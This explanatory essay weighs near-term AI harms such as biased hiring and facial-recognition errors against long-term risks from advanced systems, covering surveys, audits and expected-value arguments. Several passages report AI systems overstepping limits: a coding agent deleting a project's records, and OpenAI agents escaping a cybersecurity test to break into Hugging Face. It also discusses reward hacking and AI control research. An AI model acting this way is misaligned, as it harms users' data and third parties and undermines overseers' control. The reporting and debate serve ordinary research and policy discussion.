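# Near-term and long-term AI safety: how research agendas weigh present harms against risks from future systems

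## What do "near-term" and "long-term" mean in AI safety?

AI safety, broadly defined, is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from harming people. Researchers disagree about which harms to study. Some study the harms caused by systems in use now, such as discrimination against job applicants. Others study the dangers of systems much more capable than any that exist, including the danger that people lose control of them. These concerns are usually called "near-term" and "long-term", but people use both terms loosely, and some of the disagreement between the two sides comes from using them to mean different things.

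The disagreement becomes practical when a research group has money for only one project. It could audit a hiring system that employers already use, by sending the software pairs of applications that differ only in, say, the applicant's sex and comparing the scores. Or it could study how people might supervise an AI system more capable than they are, once they can no longer tell its good work from its bad work by looking. The audit could help applicants within months. The supervision study addresses a problem that may never arise in the form the group imagines, but if it does, far more may depend on it than on one employer's software.

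### Models, scale and alignment

Both projects concern machine-learning models, which are computer programs that developers train instead of writing their rules by hand. Training adjusts a great many numbers inside the program until its outputs match a set of examples or score highly on some measure. A hiring model might learn from past applications and recruiters' decisions about them, and so pick up the recruiters' prejudices. Language models learn by predicting the next word of a text. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden and colleagues (2023) single them out as the exception in a field of narrow systems, because one language model, OpenAI's GPT-3, could add numbers, summarise text and answer questions without separate training for each task.

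Scale is the size of a model plus the amount of data and computation used to train it. Burden and colleagues reproduce 2022 estimates that the computation used to train leading systems doubled about every two years between 1960 and 2010, about every 5.7 months from then until around 2015, and about every 9.9 months after that. A researcher who studies one model therefore has to ask how much of the finding will hold for a successor trained with many times the computation.

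Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. The term applies at any level of capability. For example, a hiring model that favours men is misaligned if the employer wanted the best candidates. Advanced systems are AI systems much more capable than today's, including those that match or exceed human ability at most tasks. Superintelligence is the extreme case, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

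### The AI ethics and AI safety communities

Two research communities have formed around these problems. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the "AI-Ethics community" as focused mainly on immediate impacts and the "AI-Safety community" on existential threats. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces their different histories. AI safety began with philosophical arguments by Bostrom and by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the control of superintelligent machines. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave the field a technical programme by setting engineers five problems: harmful side effects, unsafe exploration during learning, failure in conditions unlike those of training, reward hacking, and scalable oversight. In reward hacking, a system scores well on the measured objective without doing what its designers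 wanted the score to measure. The supervision study later took up scalable oversight. AI ethics grew out of critical theory, the social study of science and technology, and applied ethics. Its researchers work on fairness, accountability and transparency in systems that companies and public bodies have deployed.

The two communities also understand "alignment" differently. Roytburg and Miller describe the safety view as a matter of control and the ethics view as a matter of justice. If a hiring model were biased, a safety researcher would tend to look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher would tend to examine the employer, the inequities in its past hiring, and whose interests the objective serves.

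The distinction between near-term and long-term work corresponds poorly to the one between AI ethics and AI safety. An ethics researcher can study how surveillance will affect a society over thirty years, and a safety researcher can spend a career testing models that are already on sale. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 3,555 papers and found that AI ethics has long dealt with injustice and tangible harm, while AI safety has mostly tried to anticipate risks from growing capabilities. They also found that researchers in both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. The two communities still work largely apart, with over 80% of collaborations staying inside one or the other by Roytburg and Miller's count.

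### How the labels arose

The split between near-term and long-term AI safety is older than those terms. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) traces the long-term side to the 1960s, when I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that would design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. Early researchers expected human-level machines soon. When those predictions failed, most of the field turned to programs for particular tasks, and many researchers avoided discussing general intelligence for fear of losing respectability.

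Two developments in the 2010s reopened the argument. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks with many layers, began to produce useful applications in areas from medical diagnosis to self-driving cars. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a sober, philosophical book arguing that a machine far more intelligent than people might act against their interests, and that people needed to work on the problem well in advance. Warnings from Elon Musk and other public figures followed, and then a backlash. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The New York Times* in 2016 that the warnings were a distraction from discrimination that designers were already building into machine-learning systems. Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

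In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that October, Baum (2016) described one group that wanted action now because superintelligence could cause such a large catastrophe, even if it was centuries away, and another that considered this fear speculative and premature. By 2018 he was calling them "futurists", who want attention to go to radically transformative long-term AI, and "presentists", who want it to go to existing and near-term AI. A summary from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where Baum worked, defines near-term AI as AI that already exists or could be built within a small number of years, and long-term AI as mainly systems that could equal or exceed human cognition. Baum's terms therefore group people by the capabilities of the AI systems they care about.

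Baum's futurists include researchers who mainly want to build a general intelligence, and his presentists include engineers who consider social consequences other people's responsibility, so the labels do not sort people by whether they care about harm. He also called the division a generalisation, since some experts accept both claims. Later writers have often used the terms more narrowly, for two camps of people who all want AI to go well but disagree about where to start. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019) describes "two seemingly separate communities" in this sense and calls it a mistake to see their concerns as disconnected.

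### Four dimensions inside two labels

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) collected the definitions then in use and found that they relied on different criteria, sometimes within a single definition. Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to careers in AI policy defined near-term issues by timing, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also considered how well an issue is understood, distinguishing near-term challenges, whose players and parameters are fairly clear, from long-term concerns that are "less certain".

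Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions:

- **Capabilities:** whether research deals with current AI systems or with much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether it deals with immediate effects on society or with effects much further in the future.
- **Certainty:** whether it deals with effects that researchers understand fairly well or with more speculative ones.
- **Extremity:** whether it deals with effects at every scale or gives priority to those that may be especially large.

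Each is a spectrum, since a system can be somewhat more capable than today's without being anywhere near superintelligence, and an effect can last ten years. Capabilities and impacts both relate to time, so "long-term" could literally refer to either. Certainty and extremity have no direct connection with time, and Prunkl and Whittlestone treat them as motives for choosing one topic over another. The philosopher Toby Ord gives an example of extremity as a motive in an essay for Nautilus. He grants that there are serious concerns about discrimination, unemployment, surveillance and the norms of war, but says his own book is about risks "on the largest scale".

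The dimensions are related, because anyone who looks for the largest possible effects will usually have to accept more speculation. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that this tension may be a central cause of the divide, but they also think a group can find problems that have fairly high stakes and are close enough to present trends to work on.

To show the distinctions lost in the labels "near-term" and "long-term", Prunkl and Whittlestone plot capabilities from current systems on the left to future ones on the right, and impacts from immediate at the bottom to lasting at the top. The AI Now Institute, a New York group that studies the social consequences of AI, falls in the bottom left. Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI works mostly along the top, on both the left and the right. Prunkl and Whittlestone place most of their work in the upper left, among the lasting effects of systems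 that exist already or soon will, and argue that this region has had too little attention. A community can easily miss it when it splits into two clusters, one studying the immediate effects of current systems and the other the lasting effects of future ones.

Their examples are injustices from current algorithms that harden into permanent inequality, and changes in what people expect of privacy as companies collect more data. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* adds the concentration of power in technology companies. It also suggests a time span of the next 5 to 15 years for the neglected work. It chooses that span because of the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to predict before it is well developed, and by the time they are apparent it is often too late to change them.

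One weakness of the plot is that its vertical axis has no units. Readers who take "long-term" to mean decades will accept the loss of privacy as a long-term effect, but those who take it to mean centuries will want to know how a change in norms could last that long, which neither text explains. These readers could place the issue at different heights even if they agreed about everything likely to happen by 2060.

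### Four issues on four dimensions

The table roughly places four issues in the scheme, though a specialist might move some of them. An agent, in the third row, is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running commands on a computer.

| Issue | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Current | Immediate | High: an audit can measure the bias | Moderate: serious for the people it shuts out |
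| Lasting loss of privacy | Current | Decades or longer | Medium: the data collection is visible, its final effect is not | Large: whole societies |
| An agent that exceeds its permissions | Current, and rising | Immediate | High for a single incident, lower for how the failure changes as agents improve | Small to large, depending on what the agent can reach |
| Loss of control over a superhuman system | Far beyond current | Permanent | Low | The highest: existential |

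Biased hiring software is near-term on nearly every count, so the label works well enough. The lasting loss of privacy is the clearest example of a problem that fits neither label. It is near-term by capabilities, long-term by impacts, and somewhere in between on certainty and extremity. Someone who calls it "near-term" because the cameras and databases already exist will tend to study this year's breaches and miss the gradual loss of privacy.

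The agent is hard to classify for a different reason. Suppose a company allows an agent to edit one folder and the agent alters a customer database instead. The system exists, the damage is immediate, and the log records what happened, so the issue is near-term on three of the four dimensions. Yet AI that acts outside the limits people have set for it is a classic subject of the AI safety community, and a reader who equates that community with the long term will misclassify the incident as long-term. The label "near-term" also omits the risk that the same failure in a more capable agent with wider access could do much greater damage.

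Loss of control over a superhuman system fits the long-term cluster on all four dimensions, but even here "long-term" can mislead because it suggests a distant date. Someone who expects such systems within five years and someone who expects them in a hundred can both put this issue at the far end of the capabilities scale.

### Etzioni, Bostrom and the question of dates

That confusion about dates affected a well-known exchange in 2016. Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *MIT Technology Review* that experts did not regard superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He based this on a survey described in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. In March 2016 the professional society AAAI asked 193 of its fellows a single question on his behalf: when did they think "we will achieve Superintelligence", in Bostrom's sense of the word? Of the 80 who replied,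 none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that few of these experts saw a threat.

The conclusion also needs the premise that a danger more than 25 years away gives no cause for concern now. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, disputed that premise in their November 2016 reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Bostrom had explicitly written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close. He even thought that the typical dates in his own expert surveys gave too little weight to late arrival. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey and was still worried. Dafoe and Russell added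 that if distance in time were enough to dismiss a risk, people should also have ignored climate change.

They also complained that Etzioni had not asked about danger in his survey. Bostrom had asked the hundred most-cited AI researchers about it, and more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. The two surveys hardly conflicted on dates, and the Future of Humanity Institute reported a more detailed comparison that found their results similar. In a friendly published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that claims about risk need data, and said that real differences remained.

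For Prunkl and Whittlestone, those differences concern importance (how much the risk matters) and tractability (whether work on it today can achieve anything). On that reading, Dafoe and Russell won the argument about dates but left open the harder question of whether early work could help. They drew a comparison with climate change, but in 2016 scientists knew what caused warming and which emissions to cut, while nobody knew what a superintelligent system would look like. A sceptic could therefore accept the whole case against Etzioni and still doubt that research at that time would be of any use. Ng raised the same doubt in his remark about Mars, when he asked how anyone could work "productively" on the problem so early.

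Dates still matter because they affect how urgent a problem is and how much anyone can know about it in advance. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, lists distance in time as a reason for giving the risk less priority. But only two speakers gave this reason, while five argued that other catastrophic threats, such as climate change or nuclear weapons, outweigh AI.

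### Disagreements about values and about facts

Prunkl and Whittlestone distinguish two kinds of disagreement behind the choice of topic. Normative disagreements are about what people owe to whom, such as whether a duty to people alive now comes before a duty to people who will live later, or whether help should go first to the worst off. Empirical disagreements are about how fast AI will progress, how severe a given harm will be, and whether anyone can forecast or influence what advanced systems do.

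Distinguishing empirical disagreements from moral ones matters because evidence bears directly only on the empirical ones. An audit that finds no bias, or several years of stalled progress, can be a reason to move money between projects, but no experiment can show how to weigh present people against future people.

Values alone rarely settle the choice, though. Baum noticed that the principle of equality that makes racial bias in criminal sentencing wrong also leads some futurists to disregard it, because they care equally about future people and expect there to be very many of them. People who share this principle can therefore still disagree about facts, such as whether anything done today will affect those future lives. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that someone who prioritizes the worst off is likely to choose work on fairness or social justice. That is plausible, but it also rests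 on a factual assumption, because a global catastrophe might harm the same people most.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas conclude that disagreements about AI policy do not fall neatly into a near-term and a long-term side, because people combine values and beliefs in too many ways. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises their paper. The older terms are still used, though not only to describe time. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticises a focus on risks that are "long-term, low-disagreement, high-stakes", a phrase that also covers how extreme the risks are and assumes that nearly everyone wants humanity to survive. AlgorithmWatch objects to the apparent neutrality of that assumption, which in its view draws attention away from immediate harms that are harder to quantify, and from the political choices about who bears them.

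## Why put harms that AI already causes first?

A research group could defend its choice to audit hiring software with any of four arguments, which concern evidence, justice, why AI systems fail, and how fast societies adopt new technology. People who accept one of these arguments often reject another.

Some arguments support ranking present harms first, while others support only giving them a secure share of the budget. Under the first approach, a funder pays for research on advanced systems only once work on present harms has what it needs. Under the second, the funder reserves part of the budget for present harms, however large the speculative dangers look, and leaves the rest unassigned.

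### Evidence and feedback

Researchers can measure a present harm, try a remedy and measure again. They cannot do this with a system that does not exist, so they could be wrong about it for years without finding out. Ng's comparison with Mars illustrates this, since people have never set foot there and so cannot tell a good plan for overpopulation from a bad one. The argument assumes that research needs feedback to be productive and that research on advanced systems gets none.

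Audits of facial analysis show the kind of feedback Ng had in mind. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, which they classified by sex and skin type. The highest error rate was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women, a difference that a single accuracy score for each product had hidden.

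A year later Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of these women. The comparison suggests that publishing the first audit's results pushed the named companies to improve, although it was not a controlled experiment.

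Some facial recognition software still makes more errors for some racial groups than for others. In December 2025 the British government published the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the face-matching program that police use to search their national database. When set to accept weaker matches, the program returned the wrong person in 0.04% of searches for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for black subjects. The rate for black women was 9.9%. These figures and those from 2018 do not show a trend, because the earlier tests measured a different task, guessing someone's sex.

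Researchers can also measure harms from generative systems, which produce text or images. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, studied pictures that the chatbot Grok had posted on the social network X over eleven days. The group estimated from a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million pictures that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It counted people in swimwear as sexualised and did not examine users' requests, so the total does not measure how many of the images were photographs of real people altered without their consent. A regulator could still repeat the count after the company changed the tool to see whether the change had worked.

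The assumption that research on advanced systems gets no feedback is weaker, because much AI safety research tests existing models in the hope that the results will carry over to later ones. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a review of 383 peer-reviewed safety papers published up to November 2023. About two-thirds proposed or tested concrete techniques, and only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction. The review may understate the amount of speculative work, since safety researchers publish a good deal in preprints and blog posts, but it shows that not all AI safety research lacks feedback.

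How easily a harm can be measured is also an unreliable guide to how much it matters. A funder who paid only for work on measurable harms would neglect the lasting loss of privacy that current systems already cause, because no audit can measure it in one number.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply the evidence argument to forecasts. In a 2024 essay listed in *At a glance*, a guide to their newsletter, they argue that probabilities of existential risk are too unreliable to inform policy. If they are right, a funder should not set a budget by multiplying such a probability by billions of lives. But the risk could still be high even if estimates of it are unreliable. Kasirzadeh wants policy to put measurable risks in the foreground while keeping "low-probability catastrophes on the radar", which fits a secure share. The evidence argument supports a strict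 ranking only if research without quick feedback achieves almost nothing.

### Justice for people already harmed

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a black man, for a theft he had not committed, after a face-matching program wrongly linked his driving-licence photograph to a shop's security video. They held him for about 30 hours. The justice argument starts from people like Williams, who can be identified, have been wronged by somebody's decision to use an AI system, and often belong to groups that were already badly treated. On this view they have a claim to be helped now, and a chance of preventing a larger harm to other people later does not cancel that claim.

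The argument is attractive partly because it does not depend on a forecast. Williams's claim would be just as strong whether superintelligence arrived in five years or never.

One objection is that people care more than they should about identifiable victims, compared with victims nobody can name yet. Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* (2026) describes the "Promethean gap", the philosopher Günther Anders's term, after Hiroshima, for people's ability to produce far more than they could imagine. According to the article, people can imagine one dead child, but a thousand become a statistic. If that explains why Williams's case feels more urgent than a possible catastrophe, the feeling is poor evidence about whose interests matter more.

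The objection is strong against a general preference for identifiable people, but weaker against the claim to redress, which comes from the wrong itself. Someone who breaks a neighbour's window owes the neighbour a new one, even if the money could do more good elsewhere. But this obligation falls on whoever did the damage. The Detroit police and their software supplier therefore have a reason to compensate Williams and change their methods, and a legislature has a reason to make them do so. The claim to redress does not show that a foundation with no part in the arrest must fund audits before anything else.

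Giving priority to the worst off would give the foundation a reason to put present harms first, but only if a catastrophe would not harm the same people most. The justice argument therefore supports reserving a share of funding for present harms, regardless of calculations about the far future. Ranking present harms first also requires the view that a wrong already done outweighs a risk of harm to people with equally strong claims.

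### Systems that do not work as claimed

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues argue that policymakers, companies and even critics tend to assume an AI product works, and go straight to asking whether it is fair or dangerously powerful. Often the product does not work, and they group the failures into four types: tasks that no system could do, such as detecting criminality from a face; mistakes in design and engineering; breakdowns after release, when conditions differ from those in testing; and false or exaggerated claims by sellers.

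*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor in AI Snake Oil, their newsletter at the time, describes a tool that the health-software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of the facts it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. In testing, the tool could therefore use evidence that someone had already spotted the illness, which it didn't have in hospitals, where it was supposed to raise the alarm first.

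How people diagnose a failure affects which remedy they choose. Someone who sees the sepsis tool as a powerful machine with mistaken goals will look for ways to control powerful machines, while someone who sees it as a defective product will ask for independent testing, honest advertising and a manufacturer who pays when it fails. Raji and colleagues point out that consumer-protection and product-liability law already cover much of this.

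*AI's real danger is not the future*, a 2026 opinion column in the Indian Express, describes a more recent case. The coding agent Claude Code was clearing temporary files for a project that records historic inscriptions around Bengaluru when a misplaced quotation mark turned a routine command into one that deleted the project's own files. The agent took four minutes to recognise the cause, and when it tried to stop the process, its safety system blocked it twice. The project lost about 15% of its records. A single second-hand report can't show how often agents cause such damage, but this incident can be explained without assuming the AI had superhuman abilities.

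Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, applies the same diagnosis to a larger event. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, she blames OpenAI for "sidelining very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented it. She also thinks that talk of autonomous machines suits the company because it removes responsibility and makes the product look powerful. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) similarly accuses the whole industry of setting the terms of the debate about extinction. Self-interest explains the companies' warnings better than those of the individuals the article names, since Jacob Coxon gave his warning as he left Anthropic and Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak more freely.

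Khlaaf may be right about the engineering, but a system can be badly built or badly contained and still be dangerously capable. The agents needed considerable skill to break into another company's computers. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept that known security methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. But they argue that these methods won't be enough in the future, because controlling increasingly capable agents is still an unsolved research problem.

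The diagnosis argument is a good reason to treat AI failures as product failures until the evidence suggests otherwise, and to give testing and enforcement a secure share of resources. Ranking that work above research on advanced systems also requires predicting that AI systems will stay too limited to cause much worse harm, which faults in existing products cannot establish.

### Gebru and Torres on the pursuit of general intelligence

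Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024) go further and criticise the ideas behind the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that many of the people who fund and build towards AGI share a group of overlapping ideologies, whose initials form the acronym: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Broadly, their adherents look forward to humans overcoming their biological limits, to machines far more intelligent than people, or to a vast future population whose interests should guide decisions today.

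Gebru and Torres trace this outlook to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, which also aimed to improve the human stock and ranked people by intelligence. They argue that the pursuit of AGI repeats some of the damage by harming marginalised groups and concentrating power, while its supporters claim to act for all humanity.

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on what the builders believe. Engineers test a product against its intended use. A bridge, for example, must carry a stated load. A system meant to do everything has no such specification, so nobody can say how to test it properly. Gebru and Torres therefore want developers to build systems for well-defined tasks.

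The historical claim fits some prominent people. *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has spoken of uploading his brain to the cloud, and that the investor Marc Andreessen has written of becoming "technological supermen". The claim fits researchers who study risks from advanced AI much less well. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say it is an oversimplification to describe AI safety practitioners as uniformly committed to strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most in deciding what to do now. Kasirzadeh, who has herself written on existential risk, argues that extinction by superintelligence should not be treated as the only or most urgent cause for AI policy. A researcher can want to prevent a catastrophe simply because it would kill people alive today, without having any opinion about posthuman life.

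Grouping the ideologies together also hides a disagreement over whether to slow AI down. Andreessen claims in his manifesto that any slowing "will cost lives", while many people who fear advanced AI want a slowdown. And even if an idea grew out of a shameful one, its origin would not settle whether a particular system could escape human control.

The engineering argument still holds after these replies, but both sides can use it. If nobody can properly test a general system, that is a reason not to build one and also a reason to worry about what will happen if companies build one anyway. The critique is therefore a strong reason to ask who sets the research agenda and who benefits, but it does not show that research on preventing an AGI catastrophe should come last.

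### Slow diffusion and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor discussed the sepsis tool as part of a wider argument, which they also made in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that its effects will arrive gradually, over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not mean trivial.

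They distinguish invention, which produces new methods such as language models; innovation, which turns methods into products; adoption, a person's or firm's decision to use a product; and diffusion, the spread of use through society. AI can improve quickly in the laboratory and still change the economy slowly, because firms must reorganise work and satisfy regulators. They had earlier reviewed about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours involved it. Those figures are now two years old, but they still illustrate how widespread use can have a small economic effect.

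If change is slow, societies have time to notice trouble and adapt, so Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to build resilience. They define this as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). When computer worms began to spread across the internet, the lasting defence was better software, faster repairs and payments to people who reported flaws, rather than restrictions on access to computers. For biological weapons, they suggest stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would help whether or not the buyer had used AI. The Bengaluru project learned the value of resilience on a small scale and is now spending 1.5 million rupees on better backups.

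They contrast this with nonproliferation, which restricts models to keep dangerous AI from people who would misuse it. They estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, so a government that wanted to keep capabilities scarce would need ever stricter controls on what companies and researchers publish. A single breakthrough that made training cheap could defeat nonproliferation, leaving a society that had relied on it with few other defences.

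The argument is weaker where a harm does not depend on wide adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that an attacker can use a technology without waiting for organisations to adopt it. For deliberate misuse, they rely on defenders being able to keep pace with attackers, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to face real danger. They also admit that governments have done little to build resilience, which matters because it is unfair to compare ideal resilience with restrictions as governments would actually carry them out.

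Critics also question how much slow diffusion can prove. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual impacts don't establish that AI is continuous with past technologies. Its author still thinks the policy conclusions may be right, partly because an abnormal technology makes strong defences even more necessary. The case for resilience can therefore hold even if change is not slow.

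Recent evidence on the pace of AI research supports this possibility. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) reports a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Sceptics replied that Anthropic had removed much of the data from the public report, and that its spending on computing power was growing even faster. AI can advance quickly in the laboratory and still spread slowly, but faster advances leave less time to build defences. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz warns against any plan that assumes superintelligence cannot arrive in 2027, and is equally critical of plans that would fail if it took longer.

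### How Narayanan and Kapoor answered the events of 2026

In their September 2026 essay on the agent incidents, Kapoor and Narayanan revised parts of their position. They wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models before releasing them, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also wrote that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular tasks such as hacking, because they gave too little weight to how uneven its abilities are.

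The admission about testing weakens the diffusion argument most. Slow adoption protects society only from harms that come from adoption, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, with no customer involved. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI required neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs. They now see an urgent need for technical and policy measures, though they call many of the policies common sense. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want investment in control methods, tools to implement them, and organisational changes to ensure companies use them. They think extra money for control will achieve more than extra money for alignment.

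Kapoor and Narayanan also think the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reaction was fierce. This is some evidence that warnings can come before disasters. But people only know about the incidents that somebody detected, so they provide little evidence about whether more skilful agents would be found in time.

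These arguments do not justify ranking present harms first, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that they do. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they announced that they were moving away from present-day and near-term impacts to write about the medium-term future. Many of the defences they recommend would help against both current attacks and later, more capable ones. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan called existential threats a valid worry and said he was glad that people were researching them. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he defends his framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves. That is a reason to fund some of this research, since somebody has to study whether a discontinuity is coming.

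## Why work now on AI systems that do not exist yet?

A research group that chose the supervision study over the hiring audit would be spending its money on a kind of AI system that nobody has built. It could defend that choice in three steps. First, an advanced system that escaped human control might kill or permanently disempower everyone. Second, researchers may need more time to find a remedy than they will have between the first clear warning and the danger itself. Third, few people are working on the problem, so an extra researcher may achieve more there than in a crowded field.

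Facial analysis improved through a cycle of audit and repair. A permanent loss of control over an AI system would rule out that cycle, because people can learn from a failure only if they survive it and can still change the system.

Expertise also takes years to build. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years earlier and not knowing what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field he was trying to found. It now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord doubts that the uncertainty about advanced AI will be resolved before it arrives, and he expects that only crude, hasty responses will be possible by then.

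The growth of that field weakens the claim that hardly anyone is working on the problem. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made that claim years ago in *A possible stance for AI control research*, when he thought that no more than a handful of researchers worked full-time on the most promising problems. By "control" he meant what most researchers now call alignment. Ord still thinks that safety and governance get less attention now than they will later, which makes present work more valuable, but funders can no longer assume that nobody is working on a given problem.

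### An expected-value comparison

Suppose a funder can pay for one of two programmes. Programme A is certain to save 10,000 lives. Programme B lowers by one in a million the probability of an event that would kill all 8 billion people alive. The expected number of lives B saves is the number at stake multiplied by the reduction in probability: 8 billion × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000, or 2,000 fewer than A. If B lowered the probability by 1.25 in a million, the two programmes would save the same expected number of lives, and with any larger reduction B would save more.

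Nobody can measure the difference between 1 and 1.25 in a million for an event that has never happened. An honest estimate of B's effect might run from nothing at all to one in ten thousand, or from zero to 800,000 lives. The funder therefore cannot use the calculation to choose between the programmes, because the result depends on a number they have to guess. The calculation does show that a very small reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth as much as an excellent conventional programme.

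Expected value also doesn't account for a preference for certainty. Programme B will almost certainly save nobody, because the catastrophe will probably either not happen or happen despite the programme. A funder who wants to be sure of doing some good could choose A, without miscalculating, even if B's effect were two in a million.

### Adding future generations

The sum so far counts only people alive today. If future people count too, programme B is worth far more, because an event that killed everyone would also prevent all later generations. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom supposed that the Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, which comes to about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. On that figure, programme B is worth 10 billion lives, and it would still match programme A if it lowered the risk by only one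 in a trillion.

Not everyone accepts that preventing a life is a loss comparable to ending one. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in *Moral Problems of Population* (1973) that we should favour making people happy but be neutral about creating happy people. Anyone who agrees with him can use only the sum for people alive today.

The size of the future is also doubtful. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. In an invented example, if every century carries a 20% risk of extinction, a humanity that survives this one can expect only about four more. With ten billion births in each, preventing extinction now would save 8 billion living people and about 40 billion future ones, and programme B would be worth 48,000 lives. If the risk in later centuries is only 0.1%, humanity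 can expect about 1,000 more centuries, and B is worth about 10 million lives.

The enormous figures therefore hold only if the risk is high now and falls very low once the danger has passed. This is the "time of perils" in Thorstad's title. It could happen if, for example, people solved alignment permanently, but a funder who relies on it is making another assumption about the distant future.

### When to do the work

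A danger can deserve attention even when it is too early to work on it. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord compared working on a distant danger to being nearsighted. He imagined someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that AI was not the greatest danger, that she had chosen the wrong part of the problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. If she had waited, she would have known more about what to do.

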